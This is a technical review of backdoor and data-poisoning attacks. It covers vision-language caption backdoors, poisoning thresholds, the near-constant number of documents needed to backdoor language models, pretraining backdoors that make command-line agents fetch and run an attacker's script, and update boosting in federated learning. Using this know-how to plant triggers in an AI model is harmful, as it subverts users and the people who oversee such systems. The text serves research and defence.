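An attacker can adjust the weight with less computation by comparing the model's performance on clean and triggered data instead of computing separate gradients. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach in VLOOD, an attack on models that caption images or answer questions about them. Lyu's 2025 dissertation, *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, also presents the method. The attacker has a trained model but not its training data, and uses 3,000 image–text pairs from another dataset plus a triggered copy of each. A small pixel pattern is meant to make the model insert a fixed phrase into an otherwise accurate caption.

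The total loss has the α form, although the paper writes λ:

$$J = (1-\lambda)\,(L_{clean} + L_{CKP}) + \lambda\,(L_{poisoned} + L_{CCP})$$

L_clean and L_poisoned are the usual losses for predicting the next word. L_CKP is an output-matching term on clean images. L_CCP applies to triggered images. It measures the distance between the internal representations of the predicted words and those of the intended caption, so that the caption still describes the picture. After each pass through the data, the weight changes by

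$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + (I_{clean} - I_{poisoned})$$

where I_clean and I_poisoned score the model's predictions on the two kinds of data. If the scores were 0.8 on clean data and 0.7 on triggered data, λ would rise from 0.5 to 0.6 and the next pass would put more weight on the backdoor.

The rule works in this direction only if a higher score means better predictions. Lyu and colleagues say they compute the score from cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions, so there must be a change of sign that the formula does not show. The formula also does not keep λ between 0 and 1. Outside that range, one of the losses would have a negative weight and training would try to increase that loss, so a working version needs some scaling or a limit.

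The rule stops changing λ when the two scores are equal, which may not be the balance an attacker wants. Each score is also a sum over words, and triggered captions are longer because of the inserted phrase. If each word contributes a positive amount, triggered data gets a higher score for the same quality of prediction, and the rule shifts weight towards the clean losses.

Lyu and colleagues added each component separately to a default version with equal weights and no extra terms. The table shows their results for captions on Flickr8k. CIDEr measures agreement with human captions, and the unattacked model scored 113.5.

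| Version | CIDEr, clean images | Phrase on clean images | CIDEr, triggered images | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 111.9 | 62.7% | 111.4 | 99.9% |
| Default + L_CKP | 114.0 | 0% | 111.6 | 0% |
| Default + L_CCP | 107.6 | 85.2% | 109.5 | 99.9% |
| Default + changing λ | 104.0 | 0% | 109.7 | 99.9% |
| All three | 115.0 | 0% | 110.7 | 99.9% |

The default model produced the phrase whether or not an image contained the trigger. Output matching alone removed the phrase from all outputs, even those for triggered images. The changing weight was the only single addition that confined the phrase to triggered images, but it lowered the clean score by eight points. Using all three additions together eliminated that drop.

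These five rows do not show whether the benefit came from changing λ during training or from reaching a better value than the default's 1:1. A constant λ of 0.3, for example, might also have kept the phrase out of clean captions. It is also puzzling that the default model's clean scores were almost as high as the unattacked model's. Most of its clean captions contained the irrelevant five-word phrase, and Lyu and colleagues removed it only from triggered captions before scoring.

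The changing weight did not always preserve clean performance. On two question-answering datasets, the full method scored 39.4 and 60.9 on clean inputs, compared with 45.0 and 66.1 for unattacked models. With 5,000 caption pairs instead of 3,000, the clean CIDEr fell from 115.0 to 106.1, while the score on triggered images rose slightly. Lyu and colleagues suspect overfitting to the poisoned examples, the kind of imbalance the weighting rule should correct.

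### Evolutionary search instead of a weighted sum

Another option is to drop the weights and keep a set of candidates with different trade-offs, as Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) did for trigger design in *LADDER*. Their attacker controls only the training data, so the weights would have applied to the attacker's own search, not to the victim's loss.

They first tried a weighted sum of trigger size and the combined training loss on clean and poisoned images. As the weight α on the training loss rose from 0 to 1, the attack became more reliable and the trigger more visible, but nearly all of the change happened between 0.4 and 0.5. At α = 0.45, results varied widely across ten repetitions. Either a non-convex region of the Pareto front or unstable training could cause such a jump, and the variation between repetitions suggests that instability contributed.

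LADDER starts with ten random triggers, each a small change to a few of an image's frequency components. It scores each trigger on three objectives: the training loss, the size of the change and how low the altered frequencies are. To measure the loss, Liu and colleagues fine-tune a substitute model on data poisoned with that trigger, then restore the model for the next one. The search creates new triggers by mixing pairs of old ones and making random alterations. It keeps triggers that no other trigger beats on every objective, and fills any remaining places with those closest to a region the attacker specified.

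After 20 rounds, the chosen triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) above 99% on five image datasets, with 5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy fell by 0.23 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.82%, compared with 92.05% for a *BadNets* trigger, and the chosen trigger changed the image less than an eighth as much. The better attacks differ in accuracy by a few tenths of a point, so the smaller change to the image is the clearer improvement.

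The attacker still has to specify preferences for LADDER's search, but does so with target values for the objectives instead of weights. Like a limit on clean error, these targets are easier to interpret than weights. The search takes more computation, however. Testing ten initial triggers and ten new ones in each of 20 rounds requires 210 fine-tuning runs, while a sweep over λ in tenfold steps might take five or six. LADDER also does not adjust the balance between clean and backdoor loss, because it adds the two together as a single objective.

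### Whether fixed weights do as well

Research on networks that learn several ordinary tasks has tested MGDA against fixed weights more thoroughly than any backdoor study has. Kurin and colleagues compared MGDA and several similar methods with the unweighted sum of the losses. They ran each method ten times on Multi-MNIST, a dataset of overlaid digit pairs related to the two-digit images above. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy overlapped, and no method clearly beat the unweighted sum, which was also among the fastest. On their other benchmarks, no method consistently outperformed the unweighted sum once they added standard techniques such as dropout and early stopping.

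Kurin and colleagues attribute the gains in earlier papers to variation between runs or to a lack of regularization, and argue that the specialised methods themselves partly act as regularizers. Both explanations could apply to the two-digit backdoor, where the gains were one or two points and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs. Xin and colleagues argue that tuning the fixed weights is enough to match the specialised methods, in a review that Kurin and colleagues describe as complementary to their own.

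Hu and colleagues provide the main counterexample. MGDA was one of the two optimisers that found balanced solutions for their robot arm, where 100,000 sets of fixed weights had failed. That kind of failure requires at least three tasks, and the two-digit network has three. But each fixed-weight solution in their example is good at one or two tasks and poor at the rest, whereas the fixed-weight backdoor model was slightly worse at everything, so their mechanism does not explain MGDA's advantage on the two-digit network. Hu and colleagues do not specifically recommend MGDA, and suspect that no single method works best everywhere.

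An attacker who controls the whole training run can tune fixed weights, so they have little reason to use MGDA. A blind attacker cannot tune anything, so only the finding about the unweighted sum applies to them. That finding comes from networks that mostly have a separate output layer for each task, but a backdoored network gives both its normal and its backdoor answers through the same output layer.

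Equal weights would have worked on Struppek and colleagues' text encoder, where β = 1 lies within the stable range. On Dunnett and colleagues' YOLOv5 detector, results changed markedly once the weight exceeded 0.01, so an untuned weight of 1 would probably have failed. A model that sensitive would test MGDA better than the two-digit network, where untuned weights came within about two points of MGDA on every task.

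## When the attacker controls only the data

An attacker who only supplies training examples cannot set a loss weight, so the effective share of the poisoned data equals the poisoning rate p. But a training step adds up gradients of different sizes, so one poisoned example can move the parameters as far as ten others that push in the same direction. The attacker can therefore influence the balance through both the number of poisoned examples and the gradient each one produces. *TraceGuard* (2026), a method for filtering poisoned data, similarly splits a pattern's influence into how often it appears among the poisoned examples and how much those examples contribute on average.

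### The balance condition

Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters θ. Gradient descent stays at θ only if the average gradient there is zero. If g_c is the mean gradient of the clean examples at θ and g_p is the mean gradient of the poisoned ones, this requires

$$(1-p)\,g_c + p\,g_p = 0$$

The two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, and their lengths must satisfy (1 − p)‖g_c‖ = p‖g_p‖. Let g be the length of the clean gradient, and let G be the length of the longest gradient that any one poisoned example can have at θ. The mean of the poisoned gradients cannot be longer than G, so

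$$p \;\ge\; \frac{g}{g+G}$$

With g = 0.2 and G = 9.8, the attacker needs at least 2% of the training set.

In the one-parameter model, the clean loss is ½θ², and a poisoned example with value z has the loss ½(θ − z)². If z = 10 and the poisoned share p is 2%, training ends at θ = pz = 0.2. At that point the clean gradient is 0.2 and the poisoned gradient is −9.8. They cancel when weighted by their shares of the data, because 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.02 × 9.8. To reach θ = 1 with the same poisoned share, the attacker would need z = 50.

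A loss weight w would multiply the length of each poisoned gradient by w and lower the threshold to g/(g + wG). An attacker who cannot set w can get the same effect by finding examples with longer gradients, if such examples exist.

The threshold rules out shares that are too small, but a share above it may still fail. The attacker also needs examples whose gradients point in the right direction, and training has to reach θ rather than another point where the average gradient is zero.

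For a backdoor, the threshold can be very low. A backdoored model that still fits the clean data well has a short clean gradient, so g is small. In the toy model with a separate parameter φ for the trigger, g is zero at the backdoored solution, so any positive share satisfies the condition. An indiscriminate attacker wants a model that fits the clean data badly. Such a model usually has a long clean gradient, so the attack needs far more poison.

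### How much poison a chosen model needs

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive sharper thresholds by taking direction into account. For a linear classifier with two classes and a logistic loss, they compare the gradients only along the direction of the target parameters θ. Let m be an example's margin under the target model, which is positive when the model agrees with the example's label. The example then supports the target model by the amount

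$$\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

This is never more than about 0.28, which it reaches at m = 1.28. Beyond that, the model already fits the example so confidently that its gradient fades. If the clean data oppose the target model, the number of poisoned examples per clean example must therefore be at least

$$\tau = \frac{\theta\cdot g_c}{0.28}$$

If θ·g_c is negative, any positive number is enough, provided the attacker can use inputs of any size. Under that assumption, least-squares regression has no threshold, because a poisoned example's pull keeps growing with its distance, as it does for z above.

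The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends heavily on how large the inputs can be. Suppose every clean example has x = 1 and a positive label, and the attacker wants θ = −0.01, which misclassifies all of them. The attacker needs 1.8 negatively labelled examples for every 100 clean ones if the poisoned inputs can be set to x = 128, but 101 if no input may exceed 1.

Lu and colleagues tested the thresholds on image classifiers. They first damaged each trained model by editing its parameters directly, which gave them a target. They then adjusted the poisoned images to minimise

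$$\tfrac12\,\|g_c + r\,g_p\|^2$$

where r is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. They call this method Gradient Canceling. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for the target model and for models retrained from scratch on the poisoned data.

| Model and dataset | τ | Target model | r = 0.03 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 | r = τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 1.15 | 70.87 | 22.97 | 63.83 | 67.01 | 69.66 |
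| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.98 | 24.78 | 9.55 | 20.10 | 23.80 | 23.77 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 16.40 | 18.33 | 19.98 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.77 | 13.22 | 16.11 | 20.15 | 22.79 |

At r = τ, retraining nearly reproduces the damage in the target model, but this takes about as many poisoned examples as clean ones. On both ResNets, far fewer poisoned examples (r = 0.03) still cause more than half of the target model's loss of accuracy. The threshold τ concerns one exact set of parameters, and the attacker may be satisfied with a different bad model.

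The values of τ in the table are also estimates. They use the constant for two classes, which Lu and colleagues found more predictive than the limit they proved for many classes. For ten classes, the proven limit is about a quarter as large.

Restricting the inputs weakened the attack, as in the small case above. With r = 0.1, clipping the poisoned images to the range of the clean ones reduced the drop in accuracy from 63.83 to 26.77 points for logistic regression and from 20.10 to 12.50 points for the convolutional network.

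### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Gradient Canceling starts from a known target model. Usually the attacker has only a goal, such as a high ASR, and has to choose data that will lead the victim's training to some model that meets it. The survey by Cinà and colleagues treats poisoning attacks in general as a two-level, or bilevel, optimization. In the notation used here,

$$\min_{D_p}\; A(\theta^*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_\theta\;(1-p)\,L_c(\theta) + p\,L_p(\theta;\,D_p)$$

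The attacker solves the outer problem, choosing the poisoned set D_p to minimise an objective A. For a backdoor, A could be the loss on new triggered inputs plus a term for damage to clean performance. The victim solves the inner problem, minimising the ordinary training loss, which includes L_p, the mean loss on D_p. The attacker may weight the terms of A freely, but those weights do not appear in the victim's loss.

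In the one-parameter model, the inner problem has the solution θ* = pz, so the attacker can solve for z. A neural network has no such formula. Testing each candidate D_p takes a full training run, and the exact derivative of θ* with respect to a poisoned input involves the inverse of a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter. The attacker also may not know the victim's data or network. According to Cinà and colleagues, most poisoning attacks made without that knowledge use a substitute model and rely on the poison transferring to the victim's model.

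Gradient matching replaces the inner problem with a single fixed model θ. Lu and colleagues credit the method to Geiping and co-authors, who proposed it in 2021 for targeted attacks. The attacker alters the poisoned inputs so that their gradient points the same way as the gradient of A, for example by minimising

$$1-\frac{\nabla A\cdot\nabla L_p}{\|\nabla A\|\,\|\nabla L_p\|}$$

A small training step on the poisoned examples changes the attacker's objective A by about −η∇A·∇L_p, where η is the learning rate and L_p is the loss on those examples. If the two gradients align, training to lower the victim's loss also lowers the attacker's objective.

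This measure ignores gradient length, and the victim's training step also includes clean examples. In the one-parameter model at θ = 0.2, a poisoned example at z = 10 always pushes in the direction the attacker wants, so the match is perfect. With p = 3%, the average gradient is 0.194 − 0.294 = −0.1, and θ rises. With p = 1%, it is 0.198 − 0.098 = 0.1, and θ falls despite the perfect match.

Lu and colleagues similarly object that nothing guarantees where retraining will end. In their CIFAR-10 experiments with r = 0.03, gradient matching lowered accuracy by 6.01 points and Gradient Canceling lowered it by 13.73. But they had adapted gradient matching to indiscriminate poisoning, so this comparison is weak evidence of how well gradient matching works in targeted or backdoor attacks.

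### The same share with different examples

At a fixed poisoning rate, the choice of which examples to poison can greatly affect the ASR. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, added triggers to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images without changing any labels. With a small patch as the trigger, the ASR was 37% when they picked images of the target class at random and 82% when they picked "hard" ones. Clean accuracy was 94.4% and 95.0%, respectively. With a nearly invisible trigger, better selection raised the ASR from 1.4% to 82.5%.

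Wu and colleagues used a preliminary training run to identify hard images, which were those the network repeatedly learned and then misclassified, especially if it confused them with many different classes. Their explanation is that the network cannot easily classify such an image from its ordinary content, so it relies on the trigger instead.

Choosing images by their loss or gradient gave an ASR of only about 53%, which is better than random choice but well below 82%. A large gradient may mostly train the network on the image's ordinary features, and it helps the attacker only as far as it strengthens the network's response to the trigger.

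### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for an attack to succeed at every model size they tested. This is the strongest evidence that the share of poisoned data does not decide success. If it did, an attacker would need more poison whenever the victim collected more clean data. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models.

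Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one and turned into random tokens after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the models' output. Perplexity is higher for less predictable text, and they counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training at every size.

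Two further experiments varied the share of poisoned examples more directly. In the first, they planted the language-switching backdoor by resuming the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar ASRs. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the ASR for a given number of poisoned ones. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

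Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, and that this offsets the dilution of the poisoned data by extra clean text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuning experiments added clean data without changing the model's size.

The toy model with φ suggests another part of the answer. Suppose training makes one pass through the data by plain gradient descent, with batches of B examples. Each poisoned example then enters one update, where its gradient has the factor η/B. The total push from n poisoned examples does not depend on how many clean examples there are. If θ stays at zero and the clean examples have no gradient on φ, then after n poisoned examples

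$$\varphi = 1-\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big)^{n}$$

With an invented value of η/B = 0.01, φ reaches 0.63 after 100 poisoned examples, 0.92 after 250 and 0.99 after 500, however much clean data lies between them. The balance condition sets no minimum share of poisoned data here because g is zero. The attacker is limited by how many times the model must train on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor.

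Anything that pulls φ back towards zero would make dilution matter again. Weight decay pulls it back at every step, and ordinary training may too if it slowly overwrites the backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps, the ASR for language switching gradually fell. How fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why.

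They also found that the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained more of them. They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. Adam could produce this effect, since its steps on parameters that only the trigger uses would be about the same size whether a batch contained one poisoned example or ten.

Adding one backdoor does not necessarily weaken another. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models on three trigger phrases at once, with 150 poisoned examples per phrase. Each trigger's ASR stayed within about two percentage points of its value when that trigger was trained alone.

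Clean performance, by contrast, depends on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models on text with larger shares of poison and no backdoor, and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. They prove that, for a smooth loss, the clean loss generally rises with the square of a small poisoned share, as it did with the square of a small loss weight. In their models, the rise instead followed a power law with a non-integer exponent that changed with model size and training time. They hypothesize that finite training time and a wide spread of curvatures explain the difference.

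### Backdoors in agents

Producing gibberish, changing language and dropping a refusal are simple behaviours. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex ones need more data, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later stages that turn a language model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case, in which a trigger should cause an agent that operates a computer through typed commands to download and run an attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages.

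All the models were pretrained on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of them poisoned. One trigger was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear on a victim's computer without the attacker's help. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 attempts contained the malicious command.

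| Parameters | ASR, file path | ASR, rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting the best of 32 attempts raises these figures. If every prompt had the same 8% chance of success on each attempt, about 93% of prompts would succeed at least once. Best-of-32 scoring may be a fair measure of the threat, since an attacker may need only one success, but its results are not comparable with the ASRs of most other studies. The poisoned models never produced the command on ordinary command-line tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the rare-string prompts without the trigger.

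Every model saw the same amount of clean and poisoned text, so the rise in the table comes from model size. This supports the idea that larger models need fewer examples. But because the total amount of text was fixed, any change in the share of poisoned text would also change its amount, so their effects cannot be separated in this design.

The amounts of poison suggest that this behaviour is harder to plant. A rate of 0.1% is about 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The largest model's ASR was still above zero at a rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. A similar amount of poison planted the gibberish backdoor reliably but this one only weakly, though the extra training stages may account for some of the difference.

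For most combinations of model and trigger, poisoned documents that stated the attacker's rule in ordinary prose gave a substantially higher attack success rate than sample conversations that demonstrated it.

### Victims who re-weight their own classes

So far the victim has given every example the same weight. Many datasets have a few common classes and many rare ones, and developers often raise the weight of the rare classes to compensate. A poisoned example has the label the attacker chose, so it receives that label's weight.

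Suppose a dataset has 9,000 examples of a common class and 1,000 of a rare one, and the attacker adds 100 poisoned examples. Without class weights, the poisoned examples carry 0.99% of the total loss weight. If the victim weights the two classes to count equally, that share rises to 4.5% when the poisoned examples have the rare label and falls to 0.55% when they have the common one. An attacker who targets a rare class can therefore benefit from class weights that the victim sets.

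Logit adjustment has a similar effect without an explicit weight. If π_j is the frequency of class j and s_j is its score, the loss for an example with label y is

$$-\log\frac{\pi_y\,e^{s_y}}{\sum_j \pi_j\,e^{s_j}}$$

If two classes have frequencies of 90% and 10% and the network scores them equally, the gradient on the correct class's score has size 0.9 for an example of the rare class and 0.1 for an example of the common one, instead of 0.5 for both. The network has to give rare classes higher scores during training, which makes it more likely to predict them afterwards.

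The 2026 version of *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* reports results for backdoor attacks with logit adjustment, and an earlier version (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports results without it. Both use a form of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. Each pair in the table shows the result without logit adjustment, then with it. "Common" and "rare" refer to the attacker's target class, and the last two columns are averages over all targets.

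| Attack | ASR, common target | ASR, rare target | Average ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAB | 93.5%, 74.8% | 93.9%, 97.5% | 93.3%, 88.8% | 76.4%, 82.8% |
| WaNet | 95.1%, 92.2% | 96.6%, 98.1% | 95.9%, 95.7% | 75.4%, 80.8% |
| SIG | 90.8%, 90.5% | 41.4%, 72.8% | 69.2%, 84.1% | 74.0%, 83.5% |
| Label-consistent | 86.7%, 85.7% | 33.7%, 31.2% | 67.9%, 66.3% | 78.1%, 84.1% |
| Pang and colleagues' attack | 96.7%, 96.2% | 96.9%, 96.3% | 97.0%, 96.2% | 76.0%, 82.5% |

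Logit adjustment improved clean accuracy by five to ten points in every case. The average ASR fell most for IAB, an attack that generates a different trigger for each image, but rose by 15 points for SIG, which overlays a wave pattern. The study suggests that logit adjustment lowers IAB's ASR by moving the boundary between clean and backdoored images.

IAB, WaNet and SIG all became less successful when the target class was common and more successful when it was rare, as the arithmetic above predicts. IAB's largest drop was on triggered images from rare classes with a common class as the target, where ASR fell from 92.3% to 64.1%. This fits a network that has become more likely to predict rare classes. The success rates of the other two attacks changed little with either target. On a version of CIFAR-100 with a milder 10-to-1 imbalance, logit adjustment changed no attack's average ASR by more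 than five points.

The result may also depend on whether the victim counts the examples in each class before or after the poisoning. Pang and colleagues note that poisoned images can outnumber clean ones in a rare target class. A victim who counts labels after the poisoning would then treat that class as less rare than it is and give it a smaller weight.

Pang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training process, and IAB trains its trigger generator together with the classifier. Of the five attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack come closest to a data-only attack, since both are clean-label. With a rare target, logit adjustment raised SIG's ASR by 31 points but lowered the label-consistent attack's by 2.5, so its effect on data-only attacks is hard to predict.

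## Boosting malicious updates in federated learning

An attacker who takes part in federated learning can set the loss weight in their own local training, but the server then averages their update with everyone else's.

In each round, the server sends the shared model θ to a random selection of participants. Each one trains a copy on local data and returns the change in the parameters, called an update. If participant i's copy ends at θ_i, the update is Δ_i = θ_i − θ, and the server computes

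$$\theta_{new} = \theta + \sum_i a_i\,\Delta_i$$

The shares a_i add up to 1. In federated averaging, the standard method, a participant's share is proportional to the size of its dataset. Many studies use equal shares instead, which prevents attackers from gaining influence by exaggerating the size of their datasets, as Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in their paper on the *BackFed* benchmark.

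With 100 equally weighted participants, an attacker who returns a fully backdoored model moves the shared model only 1% of the way towards it if the other 99 updates are zero. To overcome this dilution, the attacker can boost the update, which means multiplying it by a factor γ before sending it.

### Loss weight and boosting factor

The loss weight λ and the boosting factor γ are easy to confuse, and Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) write λ for the boosting factor in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*. The loss weight affects which model the attacker's local training produces, and the boosting factor, applied after that training, determines how far the shared model moves towards the attacker's model.

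The earlier model with one shared parameter shows the difference. Suppose the shared model is at the clean optimum, θ = 0, so 99 honest participants return updates of zero.

| λ | γ | Attacker's local θ | New shared θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.909 | 0.909 |

Without boosting, the shared parameter cannot move past 0.01 in one round, however large λ is. Boosting by 100 gives the shared model the balance between the two tasks that the attacker chose with λ, along with the clean loss that results from that balance.

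Multiplying the attacker's whole local loss by 100 would not have the same effect, because it does not change which parameters minimise that loss.

In this model the backdoor would last only one round, because in the next round the honest participants would all move θ back to 0. If the model also had a parameter φ that affects the output only when the trigger is present, honest training would produce no gradient on φ and would leave the backdoor in place.

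### Model replacement

Suppose the attacker wants the new shared model to be a particular backdoored model X. With 100 equal shares, the attacker's update Δ_m has to satisfy

$$\theta + \frac{1}{100}\Big(\Delta_m + \sum_{i\ne m}\Delta_i\Big) = X$$

which gives

$$\Delta_m = 100\,(X-\theta) - \sum_{i\ne m}\Delta_i$$

A participant who knew everyone else's updates could set the average to any value. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) proves this for any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero.

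The attacker normally does not know the other updates. Near convergence, however, these updates partly cancel, so the attacker can ignore their sum and submit 100(X − θ). The new shared model is then

$$\theta_{new} = X + \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i\ne m}\Delta_i$$

If a parameter is 0.50 in the shared model and 0.53 in the attacker's model X, the attacker submits a change of 3.00 instead of 0.03. If the honest changes average 0.001, the new value is 0.531, very close to the value in X. Without boosting, it would be 0.501. Early in training, the honest changes might average 0.2, and boosting would then give 0.728, well away from the value in X.

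In general, the required boost factor is one divided by the attacker's share of the average. If two attackers in the same round each boosted by 100, the parameter would overshoot to about 0.56, so studies usually assume the attackers divide the boosted update between them.

### The first experiments

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced model replacement in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and tested it on two tasks. One was classifying CIFAR-10 images, with 100 participants, ten of them in each round. The other was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with about 83,000 users as participants and 100 in each round. The image backdoor made the classifier label cars with a certain feature, such as green paint, as birds. A typical word backdoor completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

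The image attacker put 20 backdoor images in each local batch of 64, an effective share of 31%, or λ = 0.45. The boosting factor was 100 in both tasks. For the word predictor, this equals the number of participants per round. For the image classifier, the server averaged ten updates and applied a tenth of the result, so each participant's update also had a weight of 1/100.

By boosting its update in a single round, one attacker immediately raised the attack success rate (ASR) to almost 100% without affecting main-task accuracy. Poisoning local data without boosting failed under the same conditions. The backdoor faded as honest training continued, but even a fairly weak word backdoor worked for more than 20 further rounds. The image results are based on little test material, because Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the ASR on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three pictures.

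Boosting also reduced the number of attackers needed when they could take part repeatedly. On CIFAR-10, boosted attackers making up 1% of participants did as well as unboosted attackers making up 20%. For the word predictor, 0.01% of participants, or 8 of 80,000, gave a mean ASR of 50%. The number of unboosted attackers needed to match this is given as 400 in the paper's introduction but as 2.5% of participants, or 2,000, in its results section, so boosting reduced the number needed for this task by a factor of at least 50.

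Other tests fit the derivation. Backdoors planted very early in training soon disappeared, while those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last. The word-prediction backdoor still worked well with a boosting factor below 100, so the shared model did not have to move all the way to X for the attack to work.

Boosting also passes on any faults in the attacker's model. For a backdoor triggered by a pixel pattern, the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images. With fewer, the local model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds.

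### Explicit and implicit boosting

Bhagoji and colleagues studied a narrower attack, in which one participant tries to make the shared model classify a particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. This is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor, because there is no trigger. They used Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 small training images of clothing and shoes, and in the main experiment all ten participants took part in every round.

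When the attacker boosted its update by a factor of ten, the shared model's confidence in the wrong label rose from 63% in round 2 to 93% in round 3 and 99% in round 4. The model still reached good accuracy on other images. Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's local data, without boosting, had no effect.

On a second dataset, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the boosted attack lowered accuracy from 84.8% to around 80%. Trying to change the labels of ten images at once also harmed the shared image classifier.

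This method is explicit boosting, because the attacker trains first and multiplies the update afterwards. Bhagoji and colleagues compared it with implicit boosting, in which the attacker includes the averaging step in the local objective and minimises

$$L_b(\theta + a\,\Delta)$$

directly over the update Δ, where a is the attacker's share. Both methods aim for the same shared model, but implicit boosting met its goal in only four of ten rounds. It also took an average of 2,000 steps per round, about four times as long as an honest participant's training.

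The one-parameter model suggests why. Starting from θ = 0, the implicit loss is ½(aΔ − 1)², and its gradient contains a factor of a by the chain rule. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining distance to the goal by 1 − ηa², where η is the learning rate, compared with 1 − η for ordinary training. With ten participants and small steps, implicit boosting is therefore 100 times slower. Adam would cancel the factor of a in the gradient, but the update would still have to be ten times as large, which would take ten times as many steps of the same size.

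Bagdasaryan and colleagues boosted the whole update. Bhagoji and colleagues boosted only the part that serves the malicious goal, arguing that boosting the whole update fails before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that Bhagoji's attack has to be repeated in every round. Bhagoji and colleagues' own results partly support this. When the server chose ten of 100 participants at random, the shared model did not keep the wrong label in every round, because some rounds included only honest participants.

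Both papers also add loss terms intended to make malicious updates look like ordinary ones.

### Norm clipping

The obvious reply to boosting is to limit the length of each update. In norm clipping, the server chooses a bound M and replaces each update by

$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\;\|\Delta_i\|/M)}$$

The server shortens any update longer than a limit M to length M, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter updates unchanged. If it averages 100 updates with equal weight, no single participant can move the shared model by more than M/100 in a round, whatever the boosting factor.

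Suppose the backdoored model X is a distance of 1 from the shared model and M = 3. The attacker's boosted update has a length of 100, and the server cuts it to 3. The shared model then moves only 0.03 towards X, so boosting by more than a factor of 3 gains nothing. To cover the full distance, the attacker would need about 34 rounds if nothing pulled the model back, or 34 attackers in the same round. Otherwise, the attacker has to find a backdoored model within 0.03 of the current one.

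How well clipping works therefore depends on how small a parameter change can carry the backdoor. The change is smallest when the trigger is unusual and the output is common. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the updates for their word predictor after boosting them by a factor of 80. The update for "pasta from Astoria is delicious" had a length of 53.3. Replacing "is" in the trigger with the rarer "tastes" reduced the length to 26.7, while replacing the output "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5.

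In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones. Unlike in the earlier experiments, honest participants could also have these sevens, correctly labelled.

Even without clipping, the attack was much less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of participants. Sun and colleagues then put one attacker in every round and assumed that the attacker knew the bound on update length and kept within it. In most rounds, about 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. A bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. The attack still worked with a bound of 5, but adding a little random noise to the model weakened it further.

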